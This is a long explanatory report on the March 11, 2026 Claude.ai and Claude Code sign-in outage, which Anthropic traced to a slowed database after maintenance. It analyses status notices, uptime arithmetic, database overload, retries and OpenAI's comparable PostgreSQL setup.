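# The Claude outage of March 11, 2026

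## How Claude reaches its users and what counts as an outage

On March 11, 2026, many people who use Claude, the AI system of the American company Anthropic, found its chat service slow or broken and could not sign in to its coding agent. The problems lasted from 14:17 to 17:11 UTC. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) attributes them to a database that slowed severely after routine maintenance. Software that uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, the Claude API, kept getting answers.

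The same models answer questions typed into the chat window and requests from other companies' software. The questions and requests pass through different systems before reaching the models, and most of what was unusual about the March 11 outage was due to those systems.

### Accounts and keys

Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, available on the web and in desktop and phone apps. Claude Code is its coding agent, which a developer starts in a terminal. It reads and edits files and runs commands, calling the model repeatedly as it works. Users of both normally sign in to an account once, and the app stores proof of the sign-in. Other companies' software connects to Claude through the Claude API, usually with a key (a long secret string) instead of a sign-in. Developers create those keys on a separate website, the Console, where they also manage billing and settings.

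Anthropic's help page *Log in to your Claude account* describes the company's subscription plans, from Free to Enterprise, as meant for ordinary use of its own apps, including Claude Code, and points third-party tools to API keys or a cloud provider. A firm could therefore have had a working customer-service bot on March 11 while its staff could not load a chat.

### One chat message

Anthropic has described sign-in and inference (running the trained model to produce an answer) in some detail. For what happens in between, for example when a signed-in user adds a question to a chat from the day before, the best guide is how similar web services usually work.

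The browser sends the text to Claude.ai over an encrypted connection, along with a session token, a string it received at sign-in that saves the user from typing a password each time. The web application that receives the message then has to check whose token this is, whether it is still valid, what plan the account is on and how much of its allowance remains. A typical service keeps these records in an application database and reads them on nearly every request, sometimes from a cache, a copy in fast memory that reduces the load on the database. Sign-in is better documented. Anthropic's list of the network addresses its software needs gives claude.ai for browser sign-in and platform.claude.com, which is also the Console's address, for the last step, the exchange that issues the token. This exchange follows OAuth, a common standard that lets an app act for an account without holding its password.

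A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the application has to send the earlier messages with each new one. A chat started on a laptop also appears on the same user's phone, so the text must be stored on Anthropic's side and not on the device. It is reasonable to guess, but not confirmed, that the text is in the database that failed. Anthropic's *Senior Software Engineer, Databases*, a job notice, covers work on systems that let millions of users interact with Claude and that have to run across both Google's and Amazon's clouds. The notice lists PostgreSQL, MySQL and DynamoDB as useful experience, but this is not evidence that Claude.ai runs on any of them.

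The request then reaches the inference layer, where the model runs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes this layer in unusual detail. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and splits each model across tens of chips or more because no single chip can hold it. A load balancer spreads requests across pools of servers. The routing is "sticky", so a follow-up question tends to go to the same server as the previous one. A shortage of chips would also show up in this layer, and surging demand was straining Anthropic's computing power in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

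The model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the application passes each piece to the browser as it arrives. In a typical design, the application then writes the finished reply to the database so that it is available for the next question. One message thus involves several reads before the model starts and at least one write after it stops. A user who sees an empty reply cannot tell whether the model is slow or has not yet received the question.

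### One request with a key

A program that calls the Claude API skips much of this. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, it sends its request to a different address, api.anthropic.com, with the key in the request's header, the labelled fields that travel ahead of the content. There is no sign-in page and no session to renew. Nor does Anthropic have to fetch the conversation. The rule in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* is that "you always send the full conversational history", so the customer's own software keeps the earlier messages. (A newer option, still in beta, lets the API hold a conversation between requests, but deletes it within an hour of its last use.)

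The API still depends on stored records, because Anthropic has to check that each key is genuine and count requests and tokens per minute against each customer's limits. The overview leaves out where those records are stored, but the checks kept working in March while the application database had problems. For customers who use Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider's identity system checks their credentials.

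Claude Code uses both paths, so a failure of the chat service's database affected it too. It sends model requests to api.anthropic.com but signs users in through claude.ai and platform.claude.com, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration*. On first launch, it normally opens a browser window for the user to sign in, then stores the login. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains that if the login has expired and Claude Code cannot refresh it, every model request fails until the user signs in again.

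On March 11, new sign-ins and refreshes both failed. A developer whose login was still valid could presumably have worked through the whole three hours, while a colleague whose login expired at 15:00 would have lost access to the same models on the same servers. Anyone who had set up Claude Code with an API key would probably have noticed nothing. Switching to a key during the outage was harder because keys come from the Console, where new sign-ins were also failing. The documentation describes Claude Code as of later in 2026, so some details may have differed in March.

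In other incidents, only one layer failed. Anthropic's status page history, as of June 10 (Anthropic, 2026), lists a 38-minute incident on May 28 in which billing and subscription management failed while chat and the API kept working. It also lists a 22-minute incident on June 8 in which requests to one model, Claude Opus 4.8, returned errors.

### Degrees of failure

An outage is a period when a service fails, or is too slow to use, for a substantial share of its users. Slowness counts because someone whose chat takes five minutes to load is hardly better off than someone who gets an error message.

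Providers use finer categories. Anthropic announces incidents on a public status page that runs on Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian, as the code samples Anthropic offers for the page show. Atlassian's categories therefore apply. In Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, a major outage (a full outage, in ordinary speech) affects everyone who uses a component, which is usually one product, and a partial outage affects only some of them. Degraded performance means that the component is running slowly, which Atlassian does not count as downtime. By November, Anthropic (2026) was listing Claude.ai, the Console, the API and Claude Code separately, along with several newer products.

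The March 11 incident does not fit neatly into one category, but "partial outage" is probably the closest. Some requests on Claude.ai were slow and others failed, while in Claude Code the fault locked out only people who needed to sign in. The monitoring site IsDown, in *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026), rates the incident "Minor", which seems odd given that sign-ins failed for three hours. If IsDown took that rating from Anthropic, Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations* may explain it. Statuspage rates an incident automatically from the states of the affected components. The rating is a poor guide to how much trouble people had, because "minor" can mean anything from slowness in one product to a partial outage in one of several, and the provider can also override the rating by hand.

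Availability, or uptime, reduces a whole period to one number:

availability = 1 − (downtime ÷ total time)

Status pages commonly give it over 90 days, which is 2,160 hours. Each extra nine cuts the permitted downtime to a tenth.

| Availability | Downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 21.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 2.16 hours, or about 130 minutes |
| 99.99% | about 13 minutes |

The March 11 outage lasted 174 minutes. If every minute counts in full, that one afternoon (morning, in the United States) used up more than a whole quarter's allowance at 99.9%. But Atlassian discounts partial outages:

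downtime = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes

With no other failures in the 90 days, the 174 minutes would leave Claude.ai at 99.87% uptime if Anthropic marked it as a major outage, 99.96% if it chose partial outage, and 100% if it chose degraded performance. The 30% weight for a partial outage is fixed, so it is about right when a failure affects a third of users but greatly understates one that affects nine in ten. The provider sets the component's state and can edit the history afterwards, a feature Atlassian offers for correcting mistakes. *Status Pages*, the documentation for a rival product from incident.io, counts a partial outage as full downtime, which would put Claude.ai back at 99.87%.

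The same availability percentage can correspond to different lengths of outage. On August 26, Anthropic (2026) showed 99.36% availability for Claude.ai over the previous 90 days, which could mean 13.8 hours of full outage, 46 hours of partial outage, or a mixture of the two. The formula also counts every minute equally, regardless of the time of day. The March 11 failure began at 10:17 in the morning in New York and in the early afternoon in London, but it would have lowered availability by the same amount if it had happened in the middle of the night.

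### Where the evidence comes from

Only Anthropic can inspect its own database, so its status posts and its postmortem, the explanation it published afterwards, are the only direct sources on the cause. However, the company chooses what to post and when. On March 23, 2026, Claude.ai had errors for 16 minutes, ending at 16:26 UTC, and the first notice, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai [retroactive]* (2026), went up at 17:03. Live posts can also be wrong. During the incident of March 2, Anthropic wrote in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) that the API was working as intended, then wrote 76 minutes later that some API methods were not. Users' reports, such as those that the website Downdetector counts, come from outside the company and show when people had trouble, but users see the symptoms and not which part of the system failed. *Claude outage analysis*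 (2026), from StatusGator, a firm that sells outage monitoring, includes API errors among the complaints of March 11, although Anthropic stated that API traffic was unaffected. Some of those complaints could have come from Claude Code users who had lost their login. Accounts of database failures at other companies can make Anthropic's explanation more or less plausible but can't confirm it. Studies that cover many AI incidents give a sense of whether three hours is long. Evidence of what people did during those three hours has to come from research on work during outages, most of which concerns other days and other services.

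## Anthropic's own account of March 11

Anthropic posted eight short notices on its status page during the incident, then a two-sentence postmortem 28 minutes after the last notice. Together they give this timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes from onset | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:17 | 0 | Errors begin |
| 14:44 | 27 | First notice: Anthropic is investigating |
| 14:47 | 30 | Anthropic adds that login and logout in Claude Code are failing too |
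| 15:27 | 70 | Anthropic is still investigating |
| 15:44 | 87 | Anthropic describes the symptoms and states that the API is unaffected |
| 17:11 | 174 | Errors return to baseline, their ordinary level |
| 17:19 | 182 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the issue |
| 17:22 | 185 | Anthropic announces that a fix is in place |
| 17:28 | 191 | Anthropic declares the incident resolved |
| 17:56 | 219 | Anthropic publishes the postmortem |

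Anthropic worked out the times of the onset and recovery afterwards and first gave them in its closing notice, at 17:28. The other times are when each notice was posted, and outside copies support them. Windows Report's *Claude AI Down for Thousands Right Now, Anthropic Confirms Outage* (2026), written during the outage, gives the same times for the first four notices, and IsDown's copy matches all eight.

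IsDown's summary lists the outage as lasting 2.7 hours, apparently counting the 164 minutes between Anthropic's first notice and its last. That leaves out 27 minutes of errors before the first notice and includes 17 minutes when Claude was already working again. The 174 minutes between onset and recovery are a better measure, though they depend on Anthropic's own monitoring and its definition of baseline.

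### Twenty-seven minutes without a notice

The trouble may have started before 14:17, the onset time Anthropic gave. StatusGator received its first user reports at 13:56, and if those came from the same fault, users waited 48 minutes for a notice rather than 27. But any service with this many users attracts stray complaints, and StatusGator, which sells early warnings, doesn't say how many reports it had by then. It sent its alert at 14:22, five minutes after Anthropic's stated onset. IsDown says its user reports began 27 minutes before the first notice, which is also 14:17. So Anthropic's time is probably about right for when the failure became widespread, even if a slowing database had already affected a few users.

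TechRadar's *Claude was down for many*, a live log of the outage, credits Anthropic with acknowledging the problem quickly. Compared with the company's later record, though, 27 minutes was somewhat slow for a broad failure. Anthropic's *Claude Status* (2026), the status page as it stood in mid-November, gives both an impact time and a first notice for several incidents. The gap was 10 minutes for errors in one model on November 8, 17 minutes for a failure across several products on November 16, and 20 minutes for a billing fault on November 14. Anthropic took longer to post about narrower faults, with gaps of 109 minutes for broken Microsoft 365 connections and nearly seven hours for a fault in signing in with Apple on iPhones. These incidents came eight months after the March outage, and Anthropic may have changed how it posts by then.

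Anthropic hasn't explained the delay on March 11. In those 27 minutes, it had to notice the errors, confirm that they were real and get someone to write a notice. It is unclear whether the company's alarms or its users raised the problem first. The time of day is unlikely to explain the delay. Alex Palcuie, who works on Anthropic's reliability team, described the team's on-call rota in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk he gave in London that month. London engineers cover the day and hand over to the American West Coast at 6 p.m. If that rota applied on March 11, a Wednesday, the whole outage fell within London's shift.

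In its first notice, Anthropic said only that it was investigating. It gave no details until 15:44, halfway through the outage, when it said that some people might be unable to log in, that others might find Claude slow, and that the API was working. This was the most useful of the eight notices, because developers who already had an API key could act on it. Anthropic then posted nothing for 95 minutes. In that time, TechRadar's reporter noted twice that the site was waiting for an update, and a colleague found Claude working on an iPhone and later in a desktop browser.

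### A cause identified after the recovery

At 17:19 Anthropic announced that it had identified the issue and was implementing a fix. According to its closing notice, errors had returned to baseline eight minutes earlier. The next two posts are both timestamped 17:22. Anthropic reported in one that it was still working on a fix and in the other that the fix was in place.

Anthropic posted four notices in nine minutes after posting none for 95 minutes, probably because someone was going through the status page's usual stages (identified, monitoring, resolved) once the work was over. In the postmortem, Anthropic dates the database's poor performance to the same period as the errors, ending at 17:11, so whatever fixed the database had taken effect by then. The company's notices have lagged behind events at other times too. On November 8, Anthropic announced at 08:39 that it had deployed a fix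 and was watching for recovery, then gave 08:32 as the end of the impact.

Alternatively, the database may have recovered without help, perhaps because the maintenance finished or the load fell, and engineers may have worked out the reason only afterwards. The fix announced at 17:22 would then have been a precaution against another failure. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out.

The 155 minutes between the first notice and the word "identified" are a poor measure of how long the diagnosis took. Palcuie described a hand-built tracker of the big changes made across Anthropic. An engineer gives Claude the time window of an incident, and Claude quickly lists what changed in it. If the tracker covered database maintenance in March, the on-call engineers may have had a likely cause within minutes and spent most of the afternoon on the repair. Otherwise, they may have been searching for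 two and a half hours.

### What the postmortem claims

The postmortem is 46 words long, and nearly every phrase in it carries a separate claim.

Anthropic says the fault was in its "primary application database". "Primary" could simply mean "main", but engineers also use it for the one copy of a database that accepts changes, as opposed to replicas, which hold duplicates and often serve reads. In either case, the fault was in a database, not in the models or the chips that run them.

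The database had "severely degraded I/O performance", meaning that it was still running but read from and wrote to its storage far more slowly than normal. Anthropic does not say how much more slowly.

Anthropic wrote that the database slowed down "following a routine maintenance operation". "Following" means only that the slowdown came after the maintenance, whereas Anthropic used "causing" to link the slow database to the failed requests. Most readers will assume the maintenance caused the slowdown, and they are very likely right, since Anthropic would have had little reason to mention it otherwise. Anthropic also had easier things to blame, such as that month's surge in demand for Claude or a less embarrassing fault at a supplier, so its admission deserves more belief than an excuse would.

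Requests on Claude.ai were "slow or failed", which fits a database that was partly working better than one that was completely down. For Claude Code and the Console, Anthropic says the fault prevented users from signing in or renewing existing sign-ins. Its live notice of 15:44 was less definite, mentioning only "some users" who might be unable to log in. Both descriptions can be accurate if most users were already signed in and did not need to sign in again or renew.

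The postmortem doesn't mention sign-ins to Claude.ai itself, which seem to have failed as well. TechRadar's reporter tried to sign in on a second device and got a message that gave delivery problems at some email providers as the cause. The database fault may have triggered a misleading message, or email may have been a separate problem that day.

In the last sentence Anthropic states that API traffic through the Claude Developer Platform was unaffected. It had to correct a similar assurance during the outage of March 2, but it issued that notice while the outage was still going on. This time it repeated the claim after the incident was over, when it could check the error rates. The API errors that users reported to StatusGator included the codes 401 and 502. A server returns 401 when it doesn't accept the caller's credentials, which fits Claude Code users with expired logins. A 502 means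 that a server got no valid reply from another server behind it. That is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, but Claude.ai's own web servers could have produced the error, and StatusGator doesn't specify which address the users were calling.

Anthropic's account has one plain inconsistency, which concerns the Console. The postmortem names it as a product that people could not sign in to, but the incident page lists only claude.ai and Claude Code as affected, and none of the eight live notices mentions the Console. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Claude.ai and Claude login down* (2026) listed the Console among the components affected by another login failure. Anthropic does report sign-in faults there, so the omission on March 11 was probably an oversight. A developer who read the 15:44 notice and decided to switch to an API key had no warning that Console sign-in was also affected.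 And if nobody changed the Console's state on the status page that afternoon, its uptime figure would not reflect the failure.

### What Anthropic left out

The postmortem doesn't identify the database product or the maintenance operation. "Routine maintenance" could mean a software upgrade, a change to how the database organises its records, a backup or a move to different storage, each of which can slow a database in a different way. Anthropic doesn't say when the work began, so it may have started at 14:17 or hours earlier. The company also doesn't explain why a routine job went wrong this time, or why it was running on a weekday morning in the United States.

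Anthropic's account also leaves out how engineers restored service. They might have cancelled the operation, switched to another copy of the database, added capacity or waited. Without knowing which, an outsider can't judge whether three hours was a good performance.

Anthropic did not publish the number of affected users or the share of requests that failed, so its record is almost useless for measuring how much harm the outage did. The record also doesn't mention lost data. One user told StatusGator that a conversation had disappeared. It seems more likely that the chat was still safely stored and a slow database failed to load it, but Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this.

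Anthropic's account of March 11 lists no steps to prevent a recurrence, which is the omission that matters most to customers. Two months earlier, Anthropic included such steps in a postmortem of only three sentences, *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). It traced two failures on January 12 and 13 to mismatched settings on its inference servers, which had led the load balancer to overload some of them, and said it had corrected the settings and added safeguards against similar mismatches. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), the postmortem for the errors of March 26 and 27, at least names the repair, a move to healthy infrastructure.

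Haste may explain some of the difference. Anthropic published the January postmortem eleven hours after declaring that incident resolved, and the March 11 postmortem after 28 minutes. A company can report what broke in that time but can hardly have decided how to prevent it from happening again. That would be a good reason to publish a fuller version later, but Anthropic does not appear to have done so.

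Anthropic explains many other incidents in less detail. On March 18 people again had trouble with Claude.ai, and three minutes after its first notice Anthropic added that login and logout in Claude Code were failing too, as it had a week before. It closed that incident, *Elevated errors on Claude.ai* (2026), after 49 minutes without giving a cause, so it is unclear whether the same database was at fault. The practice had changed little by the autumn. Of the eight incidents that Anthropic resolved between November 3 and November 16, it named an underlying cause for only one, a failure at Microsoft.

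### Statements by Anthropic's staff

Anthropic seems to have made no later public statement specifically about March 11, though its staff and the trade press have discussed that month's outages in general. *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*, a Runtime newsletter published the same week, quotes the postmortem but argues that the real problem was infrastructure unable to keep up with demand, which the postmortem does not mention.

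On March 28, an engineer who introduced himself as Alex from Anthropic's reliability team, almost certainly Palcuie, gave some support to Runtime's view in *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (2026), a Hacker News thread started by the user timpera. Asked about the trend behind the outages, he attributed it to "unprecedented growth". He wrote that a company normally has time to rebuild its systems before the extra traffic arrives, but Anthropic sometimes had to make the fixes in production, on the systems that customers were using. Maintenance on a database that is outgrowing its hardware would fit this description. Yet Anthropic called the operation routine, which suggests it had done the job before and was not carrying out an emergency rebuild.

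Palcuie also warns in his talk against blaming growth too readily. In one common type of Claude incident, requests roughly double when errors appear. When he shows Claude the graph, it concludes that Anthropic needs more servers. The actual cause is the loss of a cache, which makes the models reprocess text they have already processed. Palcuie has corrected Claude about this six or seven times. Someone outside the company who knows only that demand is rising and that Claude is down could easily make the same mistake about March 11.

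Palcuie also doubts that incidents have single causes. "It was never the rollout", he told the audience, meaning that a faulty change does damage only because a company's processes let it through. One of his examples of what a quick account misses is why a team never tested its fallback database, though he did not connect it with March 11. By that standard, "following a routine maintenance operation" is only the start of an explanation. A fuller internal one may well exist. Palcuie said he gives Claude the chat messages and meeting transcripts from an incident, along with a postmortem template, and has it write a draft. Claude marks uncertain points, and the document becomes official only after people have resolved them all.

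## How a slow database can stop chat and sign-in but not the API

Anthropic's postmortem covers how the March 11 failure started and how it affected users, but not the steps in between. Judging by how other databases fail, those steps were probably busy connections, queues, time-outs and retries. This inference is fairly safe because OpenAI has described much the same sequence in the database behind ChatGPT.

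### From slow storage to failed requests

A database answers many queries (single requests to read or change records) from memory, but it has to use storage when a record is not in memory or when it saves a change. If storage slows down, the queries that need it take longer.

The application sends its queries over connections, and a connection normally handles one query at a time. Opening a connection takes time and memory, so applications usually keep a fixed set of them open, called a pool. If every connection in the pool is busy, new queries wait in a queue.

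Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the number of busy connections:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of queries in progress, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive each second, and W is the average time each one takes, in seconds. The law holds for any system in a steady state, even if arrivals are irregular. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, similarly says that if the request rate and latency stay constant, so does the number of busy workers.

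Anthropic has published no figures for its database, so this example is invented. An application sends 2,000 queries a second, each taking 5 milliseconds, and has a pool of 200 connections. By Little's law, an average of 10 connections (2,000 × 0.005) are busy before the storage slows down.

| Time per query | Connections needed for 2,000 queries a second | Most that 200 connections can complete each second |
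|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 10 | 40,000 |
| 50 ms | 100 | 4,000 |
| 100 ms | 200 | 2,000 |
| 500 ms | 1,000 | 400 |

The pool can absorb a twentyfold slowdown, with users noticing only that pages load more slowly. If queries slow down any further, they arrive faster than they finish. When each query takes 500 milliseconds, the application needs 1,000 connections but has only 200. Those complete 400 queries a second, so the queue grows by 1,600 every second. After two and a half seconds, 4,000 queries are waiting, and a new one will take ten seconds to reach the front.

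Applications limit how long they wait for a query. If this application's limit is ten seconds, about four in five queries now time out, and the rest succeed after a long wait. A chat message needs several queries to succeed, so it is more likely to fail than any one query. A single fault can therefore cause both slow and failed requests, as happened on Claude.ai.

A larger pool would help only if the storage could do more work at once. If the storage can handle only 400 queries a second, 1,000 connections will still complete only 400 a second, and each query will take 2.5 seconds (1,000 ÷ 400). Some of that work may also be wasted, because, as Google points out, a reply that arrives after the deadline is useless, and the program that sent the request may already have sent it again.

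### Retries

Retrying makes sense after a brief glitch, and a lot of software does it automatically. During an overload, retrying adds work to a system that already has more than it can handle.

Suppose the application in the example retries a failed query up to three times, so that each query can lead to four attempts. If 80% of attempts fail, the average number of attempts per query is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95

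and the load almost triples. But the database still completes only 400 queries a second. With more attempts competing for those 400 places, a larger share of them fails, which leads to more retries. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the load settles at about 7,400 attempts a second, or 3.7 times the normal level. The ceiling is four times, which the load would reach if every attempt failed. The retries gain nothing overall, since 400 queries a second succeed with or without them.

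Retries can also multiply when several levels of a system each make them, which is why Google warns against this. If a browser, a web application and a database library each make up to four attempts, one click can produce 64 attempts to query the database. Users add to the load too, because someone whose page has hung for ten seconds will probably refresh it. The server then has two requests to handle, although nobody is waiting for the first.

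The overload can outlast whatever started it. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 such failures at 11 organisations, mostly through public incident reports. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of them. Huang and colleagues give a simple example in their slides. A system that can handle 1,000 requests a second is receiving 700 when interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Retries push the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and being retried.

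The spare capacity a system has beforehand decides whether it can get stuck like this. Huang and colleagues prove that it will always recover by itself if

normal load < normal capacity ÷ greatest possible amplification

Amplification here includes both the extra load from retries and any further loss of capacity that the overload causes. If retries are the only problem and can at most quadruple the load, a system is safe below a quarter of its capacity. The invented system handles 2,000 queries a second and could handle 40,000, so it is well below that limit and would recover as soon as its storage did. Real companies run much closer to their limits because idle capacity is expensive.

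The March 11 failure probably did not keep itself going for most of the three hours. According to the postmortem, storage performed poorly for the whole 174 minutes, which suggests that the original problem lasted that long. However, an overloaded database also puts heavy demands on its storage, so a feedback loop could have kept the storage slow after the maintenance stopped affecting it. In that case, undoing the maintenance would not have been enough, and engineers would have had to cut the load.

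The distinction also affects what counts as the cause. Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the idea of metastable failures, treat the feedback loop as the root cause rather than the trigger, because many triggers can lead to the same failure (quoted in Brooker, 2021). If there was a loop on March 11, a safer maintenance procedure would prevent only one way of starting it.

### Why some sign-ins kept working

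Under OAuth, the standard behind Claude Code's sign-in, an app typically receives two tokens, an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token with every request until that token expires, often within hours, and then uses the refresh token to get a new one. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code refreshes logins automatically, so users would seldom notice this on an ordinary day.

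A server can check an access token by looking it up in a database, or by using a key held in memory to verify a cryptographic signature added when the token was issued. A signed token carries the account's identity and the expiry time, so the server can accept it without consulting a database. Anthropic hasn't said which method it uses. But only new and refreshed sign-ins to Claude Code failed on March 11, which implies that its servers could check existing tokens without the slow database, through signatures or through copies of the records kept elsewhere.

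Issuing a token takes more work, because the server has to confirm that nobody has cancelled the refresh token, and it typically records the new token and retires the old one. Those changes have to go to the main copy of the database, because a cache or a read-only replica can't accept them. Logging out normally changes the records too, which would explain why Anthropic reported trouble with both login and logout.

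The number of people locked out would have grown through the outage even if the database got no worse. Anthropic's token lifetime isn't public, but if access tokens last eight hours and expire evenly around the clock, 12.5% of users would have lost access after an hour and 36% after 174 minutes.

In practice, tokens would have expired much less evenly. The outage ran from 7:17 to 10:11 a.m. in California. A developer there who had closed a laptop the evening before would have opened it with an expired access token and needed a refresh immediately. Logging out and back in, the usual fix for a misbehaving app, was also risky because it could discard a working token and leave the user unable to sign in again.

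Already being signed in helped less on Claude.ai than in Claude Code, because loading a conversation there probably required the slow database too. Claude Code has less to fetch because it stores session history on the developer's own machine, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### Why API keys kept working

Anthropic describes an API key as a "static credential". The key stays the same from one request to the next, so the server only has to check it, without issuing or updating anything. In his London talk, Palcuie said that a request first reaches servers at the edge of the network, then the API's front ends, which decide whether to admit it and check quotas, and then the machines that run the model.

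Those front ends need records of keys and quotas, which could have come from cached copies of records in the failing database or from a separate database that the maintenance never touched. The length of the outage makes a separate database more likely. Caches commonly discard entries after a few minutes or hours, and they hold only recently requested records. With an ordinary cache, a key that had been idle since the previous week would have failed on March 11, and more keys would have failed as the afternoon went on, but Anthropic reported no effect on the API. However, a cache designed to keep old entries while its database is unavailable could have produced the same result.

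Some Claude Code users had credentials that avoided the problem. Anthropic's documentation as of April 2026 lists credentials from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the supported types, which don't depend on a Claude.ai sign-in. It also describes a one-year token for automated jobs. If that token was available in March and the servers could check it without the slow database, jobs using it would have kept running.

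### Maintenance that slows storage

Several common maintenance jobs can slow a database's storage, and any of them could be the one that Anthropic left unnamed.

A restart empties the database's memory. If 99% of reads normally come from memory but only half do just after a restart, reads from storage rise fiftyfold. Switching to a standby copy, called a failover, can have the same effect if the standby's memory holds different records. The problem usually fades as memory refills, but the data must be read from storage, so memory refills slowly when the database is overloaded.

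An index is a sorted structure that lets a database find records quickly. To build one, the database has to read a whole table and write a large amount of new data while users' queries compete for the same storage. Changing a table's design can be worse. Zhang (2026) explains in *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* that altering the type of a single column in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can force a rewrite of the full table.

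PostgreSQL also needs regular cleaning. When an application changes one field, the database copies the entire row and leaves the old version behind. Queries have to read past these dead rows until a process called vacuuming clears them. Vacuuming a large table uses a lot of storage capacity, but delaying it slows ordinary queries.

Finally, moving a database to different storage can slow it down. The copying competes with users' requests, and the new disks may be slower or have a lower limit on reads and writes. On Amazon's cloud, a disk created from a backup can fetch each block from a slower store the first time the database reads it. The database could look healthy when the move finished, then slow down as users requested data that the disk had not yet loaded.

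A storage move or a restart seems to fit March 11 somewhat better than the other jobs. Engineers can usually cancel an index build or a vacuum within minutes, but a storage move is hard to reverse, and a restarted database needs time to refill its memory. Either could also explain a slowdown that came after the maintenance rather than during it. This is weak evidence, because an index build that went unnoticed for two hours would have caused an outage of about the same length.

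Maintenance has started long overloads before. Huang and colleagues include a 2017 failure in Apache Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many servers. The failure came after engineers restarted the servers one at a time. Each restarted server had to catch up on the changes it had missed, while the others carried its share of the load. The study also covers a 2019 failure of almost seven hours at Elasticsearch Service, whose triggers included unspecified maintenance, and a 2021 failure of more than nine hours at Amazon Web Services, which followed a planned expansion.

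OpenAI restricts this kind of work on its main PostgreSQL database. According to Zhang, engineers may make only light changes to a table's design and must add or remove indexes by a method that lets normal work continue. The database abandons any design change that takes longer than five seconds. When engineers fill in a new field for existing rows, they cap the speed, even though the job can then take more than a week. Similar limits at Anthropic would have reduced the risk from an index build or a table rewrite, but done little about a restart or a move to slower disks.

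### The database behind ChatGPT

Zhang, an engineer at OpenAI, published his account seven weeks before the Anthropic outage. It is the closest documented parallel because it describes a chat service with a similar design and more users. OpenAI uses one primary PostgreSQL server for all writes and nearly 50 replicas for reads, which together handle millions of queries a second.

OpenAI has had several serious incidents in which this database became overloaded, and Zhang says they often followed the same pattern. Something upstream, such as a failed cache, a surge of heavy queries or a rush of writes from a new feature, suddenly increases the load. Queries slow down, requests time out, and retries add more load, creating what he calls a "vicious cycle" that can degrade both ChatGPT and the API. One heavy query, which combined data from 12 tables, caused several past incidents.

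The later steps match what probably happened at Anthropic, but OpenAI's overloads usually began with too much demand, while Anthropic's began with a loss of capacity. Huang and colleagues treat both as triggers of the same kind of failure, since either can push the load above what a system can handle. OpenAI's API relies on the same PostgreSQL system as ChatGPT, so an overload there threatens both products. Anthropic's API kept working on March 11, which suggests that the company had separated its products better in this respect.

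The single primary is the obvious weak point in OpenAI's design. Microsoft, which hosts the database on its Azure cloud, acknowledges that writes became a growing bottleneck and that a few incidents affected OpenAI's services. SurrealDB, which sells a competing database, says that far better options existed when OpenAI chose this design. Zhang says that splitting the existing data across several primaries would mean changing hundreds of parts of the application, which could take months or years. OpenAI instead puts new tables in other systems and is moving heavy write traffic out of PostgreSQL where it can. He reports that the design has still achieved 99.999% availability, with only one incident of the highest severity in 12 months. That incident came when more than 100 million people signed up within a week of the launch of ChatGPT's image generator, and writes rose more than tenfold.

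OpenAI also prepares for the loss of the primary by keeping a standby always ready to take over. It has moved most critical reads to the replicas, so people could still load existing data if the primary failed. With a similar arrangement, Claude.ai could have shown old conversations on March 11 even while new messages and sign-ins failed. Anthropic's description, "slow or failed requests", is too general to show whether this happened.

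It is also unclear why a standby database, if Anthropic had one, did not end the outage sooner. The maintenance may have affected both copies, or the engineers may have thought it risky to move all the traffic to a database with little data cached in memory. A standby mainly protects against a primary that has stopped. It is harder to decide to switch when the primary is slow but still working, particularly if the same traffic might slow the new machine too.

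### How OpenAI's defences would have worked on March 11

Most of the defences Zhang describes limit how far an overload spreads but can't make storage faster. The invented example gives an idea of how much each could have helped Anthropic, which may already have had some of them.

OpenAI pools its database connections with PgBouncer, a program that sits between the application and PostgreSQL and lets many users share a small number of connections. PgBouncer cut the average time to connect from 50 milliseconds to 5. It also protects against floods of new connections, which have in the past used up OpenAI's limit of 5,000 per database server. In the March 11 outage, a pooler could have kept waiting requests from exhausting the database's memory. It would not have increased the number of requests completed, because a query that takes 500 milliseconds occupies its connection the whole time.

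**Caching.** A cache reduces λ, the number of queries that reach the database each second. If a cache answered 90% of the 2,000 queries, only 200 a second would reach the database. At 500 milliseconds each, they would occupy 100 of the pool's 200 connections, so the service would be slow but would still work. But caching doesn't reduce the number of writes, including those needed to issue a sign-in token.

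Caching also creates a new dependency. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second in a system that receives 3,000, with a cache answering 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. To limit such surges, OpenAI lets only one request fetch a missing item from the database while the others wait for the cache to receive it.

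**Rate limits** let an overloaded service refuse some requests immediately. If the example application admitted slightly fewer than 400 queries a second and rejected the rest, the admitted ones would finish in about half a second instead of waiting ten seconds. Four in five users would still get an error, but they would get it immediately, and the database would not run queries for people who had left. The company could also choose which requests to admit. It could favour sign-in renewals, for example, which are small and let a developer keep working for hours. OpenAI applies rate limits at several levels and can completely block a particular type of query. In more than 55% of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied, engineers shed load directly to recover.

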